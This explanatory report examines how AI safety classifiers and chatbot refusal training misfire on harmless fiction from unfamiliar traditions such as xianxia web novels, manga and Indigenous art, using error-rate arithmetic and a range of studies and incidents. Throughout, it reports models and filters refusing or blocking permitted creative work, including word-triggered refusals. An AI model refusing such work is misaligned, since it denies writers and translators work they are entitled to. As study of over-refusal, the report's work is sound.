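# Content filters and unfamiliar creative traditions: when AI safety systems misjudge web novels, anime and non-Western art

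## What is a misfire, and when is it cultural bias?

Companies that run chatbots, image generators and publishing platforms use automated systems to screen what people write, draw and ask for. These systems apply the company's content policy, the written rules on what its model or platform will produce, host or refuse. A safety classifier is a separate model that scores a text or image for a category of harm, such as violence or sexual content, and blocks it if the score exceeds a set threshold. Refusal training teaches a language model to decline some requests itself. Both methods let through some work that the policy forbids and stop some work that the policy, properly read, allows. A misfire is the blocking or refusal of allowed work. When a model itself refuses a harmless request, researchers usually call the misfire over-refusal.

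Some writers and artists suspect that misfires most affect the creative traditions that the builders of these systems know least, including Chinese and Korean web novels, Japanese comics, regional satire and Indigenous art. This is plausible, but few researchers have compared genres directly. Much of the evidence comes from related material, such as survey questions and social media posts.

Misfires on fiction matter because people often ask chatbots for it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) classed 195,271 of 573,453 English-language conversations, or 34%, as requests for fiction. The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection that the Allen Institute for AI gathered between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. The share is probably lower among chatbot users in general. Two per cent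 of the people who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and when Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. Their definition of fiction is also broad, and includes role play, erotica and alternate histories. Still, even 7% would mean a lot of stories on a service with hundreds of millions of users. About half of the fiction was fan fiction, and the examples include scenes from the Japanese game *Persona 4* and the Korean drama *Reply 1988*. The study measures demand for fiction and does not count misfires.

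### Where a system can stop a request

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a sword duel. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for one of the company's image generators, describes three checks. First, a language model compares the request with the policy and refuses what it classes as a violation. A monitoring model then checks the text and any uploaded pictures before they reach the image generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. For biological risks, OpenAI also uses automated systems and human staff to look for patterns of misuse afterward and suspend some accounts. Platforms that host work rather than generate it depend mostly on this kind of later review.

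Text chatbots follow much the same sequence, in which a filter checks the input, the model itself may refuse, and another filter checks the output. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models offered to developers through a programming interface have input and output filters built in. A developer who builds a translation tool on such a model therefore also gets filters that someone else designed.

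Companies stack the layers because each catches things the others miss. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports 685 violating images in a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The image check caught 87.3% of them, the prompt check 77.2%, and the two together 96.1%. Misfires can also add up across layers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that an earlier image generator's filters alone wrongly refused 5.9% of allowed requests in conversations testers wrote to probe the system's limits. With the chat model's own refusals switched on, that figure rose to 14.4%, while the share of tests without a forbidden result rose from 95.5% to 97.1%. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, the wrongful refusal rates were 0.4% and 0.7%, respectively. These figures cover image requests of every kind and are not broken down by genre or culture.

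Some interventions change the output instead of blocking it. Anthropic describes "response steering", in which its system adds instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier flags something suspect, to change the answer. OpenAI says it trained one version of Images 2.0 to respond to a suspect request with a safe picture instead of the one requested. If either technique is wrongly applied to a novelist's request, the novelist might get a tamer scene without being told, and a count of refusals would not include the error.

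Where there is a notice, it may contain little detail. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the API rejected an image request that ChatGPT always accepts. The error message attributes the rejection to "the safety system" but does not specify the stage at which it happened. A translator whose fantasy chapter is blocked often cannot tell either whether the original text, the model or the English output caused the block.

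A flag is also different from a block. OpenAI offers developers a free safety classifier, which returns a score and a yes or no for each category, plus an overall verdict, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Its violence category covers any "content that depicts death, violence, or physical injury", a definition that nearly every adventure story meets. Yet OpenAI says the policy for its 2025 image generator generally allows violence in artistic and fictional contexts. So the classifier can correctly flag a duel as violent, and the misfire happens when a developer whose own rules permit fictional duels blocks everything flagged.

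### Conventions an outsider could misread

Web novels are fiction that authors publish online in instalments, and they are especially popular in China, Korea and Japan. Many begin with the hero's death. For example, an exhausted office worker or a bullied student dies in the first chapter and wakes in another world or in somebody else's body. Regular readers understand that the death sets up the story. A classifier that receives only the first instalment scores the death, sometimes a suicide, without the adventure that follows.

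Xianxia is Chinese fantasy in which characters seek immortality through spiritual training. Its heroes refine herbs and minerals into pills in a furnace and swallow them to rise in rank, which can look like making and taking drugs when read out of context. Danmei is Chinese-language fiction about romance between men, much of it written by and for women. In danmei set in a school of martial or magical arts, the lovers may call each other senior and junior "brother". These terms mark rank among students of the same teacher and don't imply a blood tie, but a literal English translation could suggest incest.

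Japanese comics (manga) and animation (anime) often give characters of every age large eyes, small noses and smooth faces, so an outsider may mistake an adult character for a child. Regional fiction is easy to misread because it depends on local speech and disputes. Dalit authors in India, who come from castes that others treated as untouchable, include the caste insults that their characters endure. Satire is even harder to judge, since satirists may write in the voice of the people they are attacking, and anyone who takes the narrator at face value will mistake the work for propaganda.

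Ritual dress and Indigenous art raise the problem in pictures. For some ceremonies in central Australia, Aboriginal women paint designs on their shoulders and breasts and dance bare-chested, and the bareness has no sexual purpose. Māori carvers in New Zealand often gave ancestral figures prominent genitals as a sign of descent and fertility. (Machines are latecomers to this particular error. Some nineteenth-century missionaries found the carvings obscene and had the offending parts cut off.)

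These examples show where a filter could misread a work, but they are not recorded misfires. A genre's conventions also do not make everything in it harmless. Some xianxia dwells on torture, some danmei is sexually explicit, and some manga sexualises characters who are children. A filter that blocks such work may be applying its policy correctly.

### Two ways to count errors

The false positive rate is the share of allowed items that a system wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that actually break the rule. People often confuse the two measures, but they have different denominators. An author of harmless stories cares about the false positive rate because it is the chance that their work will be wrongly blocked. For a moderator reviewing a queue of flagged items, precision matters more, since lower precision means more time wasted on items that broke no rule.

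A classifier in OpenAI's 2025 image generator shows how much precision and the false positive rate can differ. It identifies realistic images of children among uploaded pictures so that the system can refuse to edit them. OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 images, of which 1,113 were realistic pictures of children. It caught 97% of those (a third measure, called recall), and its precision was 80%. It therefore caught about 1,080 of the children's pictures and flagged about 1,350 images in total, so around 270 flags were wrong. Those 270 came from roughly 2,900 images that were not realistic pictures of children, a false positive rate of about 9%.

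If the same classifier screened 10,000 uploads that included only 100 realistic pictures of children, it would catch 97 and wrongly flag about 900 others. Its precision would drop to about 10% simply because forbidden items were rarer. OpenAI also tuned it to label borderline cases "child", knowing that this would misclassify some young-looking adults. A company may knowingly accept such misfires in order to miss fewer real violations. The test included drawn as well as realistic pictures, but it was about recognizing photographs, so its error rates do not carry over to creative work.

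Comparing genres would require a separate false positive rate for each. Such breakdowns are hard to find even for the most serious category of harm. A Tech Policy Press article on detectors of child sexual abuse material notes that an engineer choosing between products typically cannot find out how one performs across dimensions such as gender and skin tone. None of the OpenAI documents above gives an error rate by genre.

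### Three separate claims

A complaint that filters are biased against, say, xianxia usually contains three claims:

- Filters wrongly block fiction.
- Filters wrongly block some genres more than others.
- Unfamiliarity with the genre is the cause.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, and only the last is what most complainants mean by cultural bias. Evidence for the first is easy to find, but it doesn't show whether the others are true.

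In July 2026, the chat platform Discord, which has more than 200 million monthly users according to Windows Central, admitted to banning about 8,400 accounts over harmless pictures. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* lists grids, spreadsheets, chessboards and game images among the pictures. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a user who reported a permanent ban for alleged child sexual abuse material over a screenshot from the building game Minecraft.

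*Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a forum post by donn, reproduces a thread on X in which Discord explained the bans. The platform's systems compare uploads with known harmful material and flag close resemblances. "This kind of similarity matching can produce false positives," the company wrote, so staff review every flag. Discord meant to pause an account's uploads during that review, but a bug banned the account instead and kept the ban in place after staff cleared the user. The bug had affected about 8,200 accounts since May, and it affected another 200 in one weekend.

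So there were two faults, a bad match and a bad account rule, and only the first was an error of judgement about a picture. Secondary sources blur this distinction. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users*, says the flags bypassed human review, whereas Discord said that reviewers reached the right answer but their decisions had no effect. Press reports also tied all 8,000 or more bans to grids, but Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, quoted by GMX, attributed only about 200 to "grid-like images" and the rest to other harmless pictures.

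Culture does not explain a ban over a picture of a chessboard. The system matches images by visual resemblance, and grids are among the most familiar images. Most of the bans did not involve creative work either. But the burden was probably uneven. Minecraft shows a player's belongings in a grid, so people who posted Minecraft screenshots would have run a higher risk than people who posted sunsets. Anyone who sorted that weekend's bans by hobby might have found a real gap between groups and wrongly blamed it on a system that did not understand gamers. The banned accounts are about 0.004% of monthly users, but the false positive rate is unknown because Discord has not said how many harmless pictures it scanned.

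Raw counts of flags are weaker evidence than they look, because genres differ in how much restricted content they contain. In WildChat, for example, a conversation is labeled "toxic" if either of two automated tools flagged any turn in it. Gupta and colleagues report the label on 35% of the fiction and 17% of all conversations. Without the fiction, the rate is only about 7%, so the tools flagged fiction nearly five times as often as everything else. But sexually explicit requests make up 27% of the fiction and about 1.5% of the rest, so even a filter that made no mistakes would flag fiction far more often.

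In a hypothetical example, genres A and B each have 1,000 chapters, and the same filter catches 90% of forbidden chapters and wrongly flags 4% of allowed ones in each genre.

| | Genre A | Genre B |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters that break the policy | 200 | 50 |
| Forbidden chapters flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Allowed chapters flagged | 32 of 800 | 38 of 950 |
| All flags | 212 | 83 |
| False positive rate | 4% | 4% |
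| Precision | 85% | 54% |

Authors in genre A receive two and a half times as many flags, though a harmless chapter is equally likely to be flagged in either genre. Comparing precision, the share of flags that are correct, misleadingly suggests a bias against genre B instead. A flag there is much more likely to be wrong, but only because genre B has fewer forbidden chapters.

Even unequal false positive rates between genres would not prove cultural bias. In a genre with many permitted sword fights, the allowed chapters lie closer to the threshold for violence than those in a genre with little fighting, so a filter may wrongly flag more of them even if it treats both genres alike. Isolating the effect of genre requires comparing passages with the same content.

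### A matched comparison

A matched comparison tests two works that differ in genre or cultural setting but not in the content the policy restricts. In an invented example, writers prepare 200 harmless scenes, each in a xianxia version and a Western fantasy version. In one scene, a wounded apprentice takes a remedy before a duel, which is a golden pill from the sect's furnace in the xianxia version and a potion from the abbey's still in the Western one. Readers who know both genres confirm that the policy allows all 400 texts. One classifier then scores every text at the same threshold.

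Suppose that it flags only the xianxia version in 24 pairs and only the Western version in 9. In the other 167 pairs the two versions get the same verdict, whether both pass or both fail. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, sets those 167 aside, because they carry no information about which version fares worse. If genre made no difference, each of the 33 split pairs would be a coin toss, and one would expect about 16 or 17 on each side. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

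(24 − 9)² / (24 + 9) = 225 / 33 ≈ 6.8

By luck alone, a value at least that large would turn up about 9 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.009). That formula is approximate, and with only 33 split pairs it is better to count the coin tosses exactly, which gives about 14 in 1,000. OpenAI's Images 2.5 document uses the exact version to compare new image models with an older one on the same prompts. All of those prompts aim at forbidden pictures, so the comparison doesn't cover harmless requests, but the same method would work for them.

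The size of the gap matters as much as the p-value. The false positive rate is 7.5 percentage points higher for the xianxia versions than for the Western ones, or 15 more scenes in 200. Given the sample, the plausible range is about 2 to 13 points. An author would notice a 13-point gap but might put a 2-point gap down to bad luck.

If the scenes were sound, the result would be good evidence that this classifier, at this threshold, wrongly flags xianxia more often than Western fantasy with the same events. It would not establish the rate for published xianxia, since real chapters are longer and rougher than scenes that researchers write to order. Another company's filter might behave differently. If the 200 scenes were variations on a dozen templates, the pairs would not be independent and the p-value would be too small. A team that ran the test on twenty genres could also expect about one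 "significant" gap at the usual 5% level even if no gap existed. OpenAI notes that it did not correct its own comparisons for this.

The result would also not establish the cause. Unfamiliarity is one possibility, since the classifier's training data may have held little xianxia. But the xianxia versions might also use more words like "blood" and "demon", read like stiff translations, or say "pill" where the Western ones say "potion". Even a classifier trained on plenty of xianxia could react to a word like "pill". OpenAI says its free classifier may have a related weakness, which it calls counterfactual bias towards certain demographic attributes. Roughly, this means that the verdict shifts when only the group in a sentence changes. To reduce this bias, the company trained an earlier version on template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap sometimes with a group of people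 and sometimes with an object like a black blanket. These single sentences are much simpler than a chapter of fiction, but they show how to vary one ingredient at a time.

The same approach would separate the rival explanations for xianxia. Researchers could swap "pill" for "potion" and keep the rest of the scene unchanged. They could write a third version in an invented fantasy setting that is equally unfamiliar to the classifier but has no Chinese elements. Or, if the system can read instructions, they could add a two-line note explaining the pills and ranks. Without the note, the verdict is a culture-blind judgement, one made with no information about where the work comes from. If the note removes the difference in verdicts and an unrelated note of equal length does not, the most likely cause is the system's lack of information about the genre. If swapping the one word removes the difference,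 the problem is the word "pill", and a Western thriller about a pharmacist may be misjudged too.

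## How does harmless work from an unfamiliar genre get blocked?

In an invented English passage from a xianxia web novel, a young disciple named Wen Lan coughs up black blood on the steps of her sect's hall. Her senior brother hands her a pill he refined from snake venom and tells her to swallow it, though it will hurt until dawn. In the courtyard, a rival known as the Blood Demon laughs and says the two of them are courting death.

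Regular xianxia readers would find nothing alarming in this passage. Black blood usually means that poison is leaving the body, so Wen Lan is getting better, and the pill is medicine. "Blood Demon" is a typical xianxia title for a powerful fighter from a disreputable school, and "courting death" is a stock insult before a duel. Even if the content policy allows fictional violence and restricts nothing else in the scene, a filter can still block the passage by mistake. The causes can arise at several points, some long before anyone submits the text. Researchers have demonstrated some of these causes in experiments, but mostly with tweets, image prompts and chatbot requests. It is still an inference that any of them affects xianxia.

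### Few examples in the training data

To build a safety classifier, engineers collect texts with labels such as "violent" or "safe" and adjust the model until its scores match the labels. If the collection contains plenty of threats, news and chat but hardly any xianxia, little in training lowers the violence score of a harmless scene with a venom pill. The score then depends on the training text the scene most resembles, which might be a message about poisoning someone.

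The best evidence that gaps in training data make filters wrongly flag harmless text comes from dialects. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, took 2,400 harmless picture captions, had a language model rewrite each one in five other varieties of English, and ran every version through image-prompt filters. NSFW-T, an open-source filter from 2022, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the captions in standard American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The score for one caption, about a laptop on an unmade bed, rose from 0.07 to 0.69 in the African American English version, which described the laptop as "sittin' on them wrinkled sheets".

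Odd spelling alone did not explain the gap. When Kim and colleagues added random typos that changed the captions by a similar amount, on a standard numerical measure of meaning, NSFW-T's false positive rate barely changed. They then retrained the same type of model on different mixtures of text. With standard American English alone, its false positive rates on the dialects and the standard differed by 11.5 percentage points on average, although this varied a lot between training runs. The gap disappeared with equal shares of all six varieties, and fell below 0.2 points even when only 1% of the training text was in dialect.

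This is a demonstrated cause, at least for one small classifier and machine-written dialect. The result also suggests that training a filter on a modest amount of xianxia might help a lot. But the test captions came from the same source as the training captions, and real novels would vary much more. Unfamiliarity also did not always increase false positives. NSFW-T treated Indian English almost exactly like standard English, and its false positive rate on Jamaican English was 7.5 points lower. OpenAI's moderation service, which Kim and colleagues also tested, wrongly flagged no more than 0.25% of the captions in any variety.

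Extending the result to genre is an inference, because dialect changes grammar and spelling, whereas xianxia changes the objects, titles and events in a story. Still, safety data plausibly contain little xianxia. François and colleagues note that existing filters focus mainly on chatbot conversations in English. Multilingual training data may not fill the gap, because builders often make it by translating English examples, and even a perfect Yoruba translation of an English request would contain no Yoruba storytelling. Translations can also be hard to check. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open multilingual classifier, reports that a second model checked whether translated harmful requests kept their original intent. The builders switched off this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba because even leading models could not do it reliably.

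### Labels from people who do not know the genre

Adding xianxia to the training data helps only if the labels are right. An annotator who reads about Wen Lan's pill between a spam message and a death threat may well label it as poisoning or self-harm. The classifier then learns to repeat that mistake.

Research on Twitter posts has shown that labels depend on who gives them and what they know. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its dialect. This experiment is the closest this early work comes to testing culture-blind judgement, because only the information about the tweet changed.

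In a follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, and another 173 to rate 571 posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic. So the same annotator could both miss abuse of a group and overrate the toxicity of its ordinary speech. These are correlations within one country, and the posts were not fiction.

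Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, widened the comparison to 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries, who relabelled 600 items from existing datasets, half on hate speech and half on whether an action was socially acceptable. Overall, the datasets and models agreed most with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. On social acceptability, for example, GPT-4's verdicts correlated at 0.74 with the ratings of people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and at 0.47 with those of people from Latin America.

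But the correlation was also 0.74 for the group that the study calls Confucian, which covers East Asian countries such as China, Japan and South Korea. Most of these web novels come from those countries, so the result doesn't fit a simple account in which misjudgement grows with distance from America. It doesn't rule out a problem with xianxia either, because a person can agree with most of a model's judgements about manners and still disagree with it about venom pills. The East Asian sample was also small, with 528 ratings against 8,289 from English-speaking countries.

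Often nobody can check who the annotators were. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and some indication of where they came from. In one of the eight, the hate-speech half of *NLPositionality*, 97% of the raters belonged to a single cultural zone. This information doesn't show whether the raters had ever read a web novel, and where they live is a poor guide to that, since someone in Ohio may know xianxia better than someone in Beijing.

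Whether an error is visible also depends on who labels the data. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), only African American annotators fluent in African American Vernacular English labelled the tweets that used it heavily. Judged by their labels, a popular emotion detector called SpanEmo wrongly found anger in 60% of those tweets, compared with 25% of tweets in general American English. The study concerns emotion, not safety, but a safety classifier could have a similar gap that stays hidden as long as outsiders label the test data.

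Builders increasingly use language models as annotators, which makes the labels more consistent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that three people failed to agree on about 301 of every 1,000 conversations when deciding whether the intent was a non-violent crime, while three language models with detailed written definitions failed to agree on 84. But consistent labels can still be wrong, as they would be if all three models took Wen Lan's medicine for a poisoning.

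Familiarity with a genre may not be enough for writers to label their own work well. In *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, Qiao and Pope (2022) trained classifiers on the ratings that fan fiction writers chose for their stories. The classifiers did poorly with several rating levels and better with two, and the researchers found some evidence that the writers' ratings were often wrong. This is one of the few studies in this report that examine creative work itself.

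### Words that change their meaning

Wen Lan's short scene contains the words "blood", "demon", "venom" and "death". A classifier can learn to weight such words heavily because most of the training examples that contain them are harmful.

There is good evidence that single words can make chatbots refuse harmless requests. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied harmless requests that eight open models tended to refuse. When they replaced one influential word in each request with a synonym that had no harmful association, refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an uninfluential word changed refusals by 2 points at most. They also added a strongly loaded word to harmless requests that one of the models almost never refused, and refusals rose by 37 points more than with a neutral word. The words with the strongest effects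 were mostly sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime, so "demon" may have a much weaker effect or none.

Separate classifiers have a similar weakness. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as sentences that quote an insult in order to condemn it. In English, a plain word list flagged 53% of them. Three recent guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers, flagged between 26% and 61%. The sentences were deliberately difficult, and the guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, so error rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

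Sabadin and colleagues also describe an older test that may be more relevant to genre. Four systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of sentences right when they contained reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Their explanation is that the systems had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but few friendly uses of slurs. By the same logic, a classifier that has seen many stories about wizards killing dragons could still misjudge "courting death", which a literal-minded reader might take for a reference to suicide.

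Direct evidence from creative material complicates the argument about culture, because the examples come from American popular culture. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's analysis of real conversations with its chatbot, found that the company's classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful. *YouthSafe* (2025) reports that a safety model mistook role play with film characters such as Deadpool and Michael Myers for real violence. Dungeons & Dragons is among the games most written about in English, so violent vocabulary can evidently trigger a false flag even when the culture is familiar. Neither source gives rates by genre.

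Whether a block is an error can also depend on which rule the system is meant to apply. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that language models wrongly flagged inoffensive text with positive wording, which is an error under almost any rule. It also counted some blocks of requests that mention harmful procedures as errors, but acknowledged that many real platforms might reasonably block them. A children's reading app may be right to block text about Wen Lan's venom pill, while a site for adult fantasy would not be.

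### A page without the book

Suppose the previous chapter explained the poison and the cure. If the system checks text in pieces, the classifier may receive only the page where a man gives a bleeding girl something made of venom and tells her to swallow it. From that page alone, even a careful human reader couldn't be sure he means well.

Sabadin and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an invented example. The message "don't tell your mum about our chats" may be grooming when an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old, but it is harmless when the child's older sibling sends it about a surprise present. No system that receives only the message can distinguish the two cases, because the text doesn't show who sent it or why.

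It makes sense that a filter can misjudge a harmless excerpt cut off from its story, but no one knows how often this happens with novels. Researchers could find out by scoring harmless pages with and without a summary of the story. Adding the whole previous chapter would explain the poison, but it might help less than hoped because several thousand more words could also raise the score.

### Where the threshold falls

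Each fault described so far can slightly raise the score of Wen Lan's scene. Whether a small rise leads to a block depends on the threshold. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless passages in a familiar genre follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the threshold is 2 standard deviations above the mean. The classifier then flags 2.3% of those passages. Now suppose the scores for harmless passages in an unfamiliar genre follow the same curve, but with a mean half a standard deviation higher. The threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above that mean, so the classifier flags 6.7% of the harmless passages in that genre.

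In symbols, if Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, the two rates are 1 − Φ(2) and 1 − Φ(1.5). A modest shift in scores has nearly tripled the false positive rate. The effect depends on where the threshold stands:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the familiar genre's mean | False positive rate, familiar genre | False positive rate, unfamiliar genre | Ratio |
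|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

A more lenient threshold helps authors in both genres and shrinks the gap between their misfire rates from 15 percentage points to about half a point, but the ratio between the rates grows. A company could therefore correctly report that misfires had become rare, while critics correctly reported that the disparity had got worse.

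Real scores are rarely so tidy, but shifts of this size do occur. If NSFW-T's scores followed bell curves of equal width, the jump from 15.6% to 43.8% between standard American and Chicano English would be a shift of about 0.85 standard deviations. Sabadin and colleagues found an even larger difference between languages. One of their five systems, an open toxicity classifier, gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, with the same threshold of 0.5 for both. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison between xianxia and Western fantasy.

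### The case for a cautious threshold

Why would anyone accept a threshold that blocks many harmless passages? Let p be the probability that a passage breaks the policy, M the cost of missing it if it does, and F the cost of a misfire. Blocking is the better choice when the expected cost of letting the passage through is higher:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If blocking a harmless passage is as bad as letting through one that breaks the rule, the system should block anything more likely than not to break the rule. If letting one through is 99 times as bad, the system should block anything with more than a 1% chance of breaking the rule. About 99 in 100 passages just above that threshold are harmless, and blocking them is still right if the ratio is right. For material that sexualises children, many people would put the ratio far above 99.

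Filters also miss fiction that they should block. *Kahaani* (2024), which describes a storytelling system for children, tested whether language models could spot unsuitable stories in Project Gutenberg, an online library of older books. GPT-4o wrongly approved 9% of the unsuitable stories, and a small Llama model approved 39%. (The paper calls these false positives because it counts an approved story as a "positive".) Anthropic's classifiers, which misjudged Dungeons & Dragons, also often missed translations of sexually explicit text that the company's policy forbade. They flagged only 60% of a group of conversations that asked for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. A company that responded to complaints by exempting anything labelled as fiction would let more of this material through.

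Some reported misfires may not be mistakes at all. *GLiGuard* (2026) examines safe-labelled prompts that its guard model flagged and reports that a notable portion had debatable labels. Some of the prompts asked about lethal methods or covert poisoning. Published false positive rates can therefore be too high, particularly on test sets built from borderline cases.

Lowering a filter's sensitivity can also hurt the people the change is supposed to help. Sabadin and colleagues point out that a threshold lenient enough to spare a dialect's harmless speech also lets through more abuse aimed at its speakers. In the dialect tests, OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged the harmless captions, but it caught only 30% of the harmful prompts in standard American English, against 72% for NSFW-T, which flags harmless text more readily. The OpenAI service's catch rate was 4.6 percentage points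 lower in Jamaican English. The two filters follow different policies, so the comparison is imperfect, but someone who looked only at false alarms would have picked the filter that missed the most harmful prompts.

The argument for caution has two limits. First, it depends on whose work is wrongly removed. *MONET* (2026) describes an image collection that excluded any picture flagged by at least one of several detectors, accepting some false positives in return for fewer misses. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless pictures, that rule removes between 1% and 3% of them, depending on how much the errors overlap. The collection can spare them because it still has 118.6 million images, but a novelist is usually working on one book, and a lost chapter is a larger share of that.

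Second, the formula works only if p is a real probability, and a score of 0.83 for a harmless Portuguese sentence plainly isn't one. If xianxia scores run high because the classifier was trained on little of it, a threshold that the company chose for a 1% risk may block xianxia at a risk of 0.1%. The company's judgement about the harm of misses and wrongful blocks can't justify this stricter rule. The harm of missing child abuse material also doesn't justify the same caution about duels, where a miss may do very little harm.

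### When the model itself refuses

Even if Wen Lan's scene passes the classifier, a chatbot may refuse when the author asks it to write what happens next. Refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals. A request such as "explain how to poison my neighbour's tea" also contains harmless wording about drinks and neighbours, and the model can learn to associate that wording with refusing too.

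*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed this in small, older open models. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests but keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. A version of Llama 3 already modified to refuse very little turned down 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When the researchers mixed in ordinary helpful answers, it refused 71%, and this fell to 45% for paraphrases that kept only the general idea. The model therefore refused harmless requests less often when they were less similar to the harmful examples.

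How far refusal spreads to harmless requests depends on the harmless examples in the training mix. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the same model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. With only 248 harmless examples that closely resembled the harmful ones, it refused 1%, but the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8% on one test set. For fiction, this suggests that a few hundred harmless poisoning scenes from fantasy novels might reduce mistaken refusals more than thousands of unrelated examples, such as cooking tips, but the researchers didn't test this.

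Larger commercial models seem to have much less of this problem, at least with published books. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) ran 40,800 tests on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the tests concerned books that someone had restricted. The models refused 30 times, or 0.07%, and 27 of those refusals concerned restricted books. The difference between the two groups is measurable but tiny, which counts against any claim that refusal training makes models avoid whole literary topics. The tests don't show how models treat a request to continue an unpublished web novel, and a refusal count leaves out answers that come with a warning.

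### Fifty chapters

Web novelists risk a wrongful block with every chapter. If a system wrongly blocks 2% of harmless chapters and the errors are independent, a harmless 50-chapter book has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of passing without a blocked chapter. At the 6.7% rate of the unfamiliar genre above, the probability is about 3%. Popular web novels often run to many hundreds of chapters, and at 500 chapters almost no book would pass without a blocked chapter, even at the 2% rate.

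The 2% rate is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4% of content based on Wikipedia articles between July and September 2025. It flagged topics that are politically sensitive in China most often, usually for violence. However, the material was encyclopedic, and many of the flags may have correctly identified descriptions of violent events.

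The assumption of independence is much weaker. The Blood Demon is likely to appear in both chapter 12 and chapter 40, and the same author (or translator) describes him in the same phrases. If his title pushed one chapter over the threshold, it will probably push others over too. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this. They measured how strongly each of about 70,000 words pushed one model towards refusal, using 48 harmless requests that the model tended to refuse. The word rankings from two halves of the requests had a correlation of 0.95, so the same words tended to push the model towards refusal whatever the request was about. They tested short requests, not chapters, so repeated errors within a novel remain an inference, though a well-supported one.

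The same average error rate can then fall on authors in very different ways:

| How a 2% average error rate could arise | 50-chapter books that pass untouched | Average number of blocked chapters in each error-prone book |
|---|---|---|
| Every book has a 2% rate | 36% | 1 |
| One book in 4 has an 8% rate, the others none | 75% | 4 |
| One book in 20 has a 40% rate, the others none | 95% | 20 |

In the last case, 19 authors out of 20 would say the filter works perfectly, and the other would lose 20 chapters. If the platform also suspends accounts after several violations, that author could lose the account because the filter repeated one mistake. Appealing chapter by chapter would not help much, because the Blood Demon also appears in the next chapter.

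Clustered errors also make it harder to measure how a filter treats a genre. Fifty chapters of one novel provide much less information than fifty chapters from different novels, so Sabadin and colleagues recommend treating cases by the same author as a single cluster when testing for gaps between groups. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the total number of chapters by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of chapters per book and r is the correlation between errors in the same book. With 50 chapters per book and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so a study of 1,000 chapters from 20 novels would be about as precise as a study of 170 unrelated chapters.

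## What happens when AI translates or screens web novels and other fiction?

A developer was using Google's Gemini model to translate *Versatile Mage*, a popular Chinese fantasy web novel, into Ukrainian. In *Completely absurd "Prohibited Content" blocks on literal fiction translations*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the developer reports getting the error "Prohibited Content" 20 times in a row. In the chapter being translated, a fire spirit gains the power to switch between a childlike form, described as a "loli" (anime slang for a young or young-looking girl), and an adult form, described as an "enticing belle". The developer says that nothing in the chapter is sexual and blames a filter that reacts to keywords.

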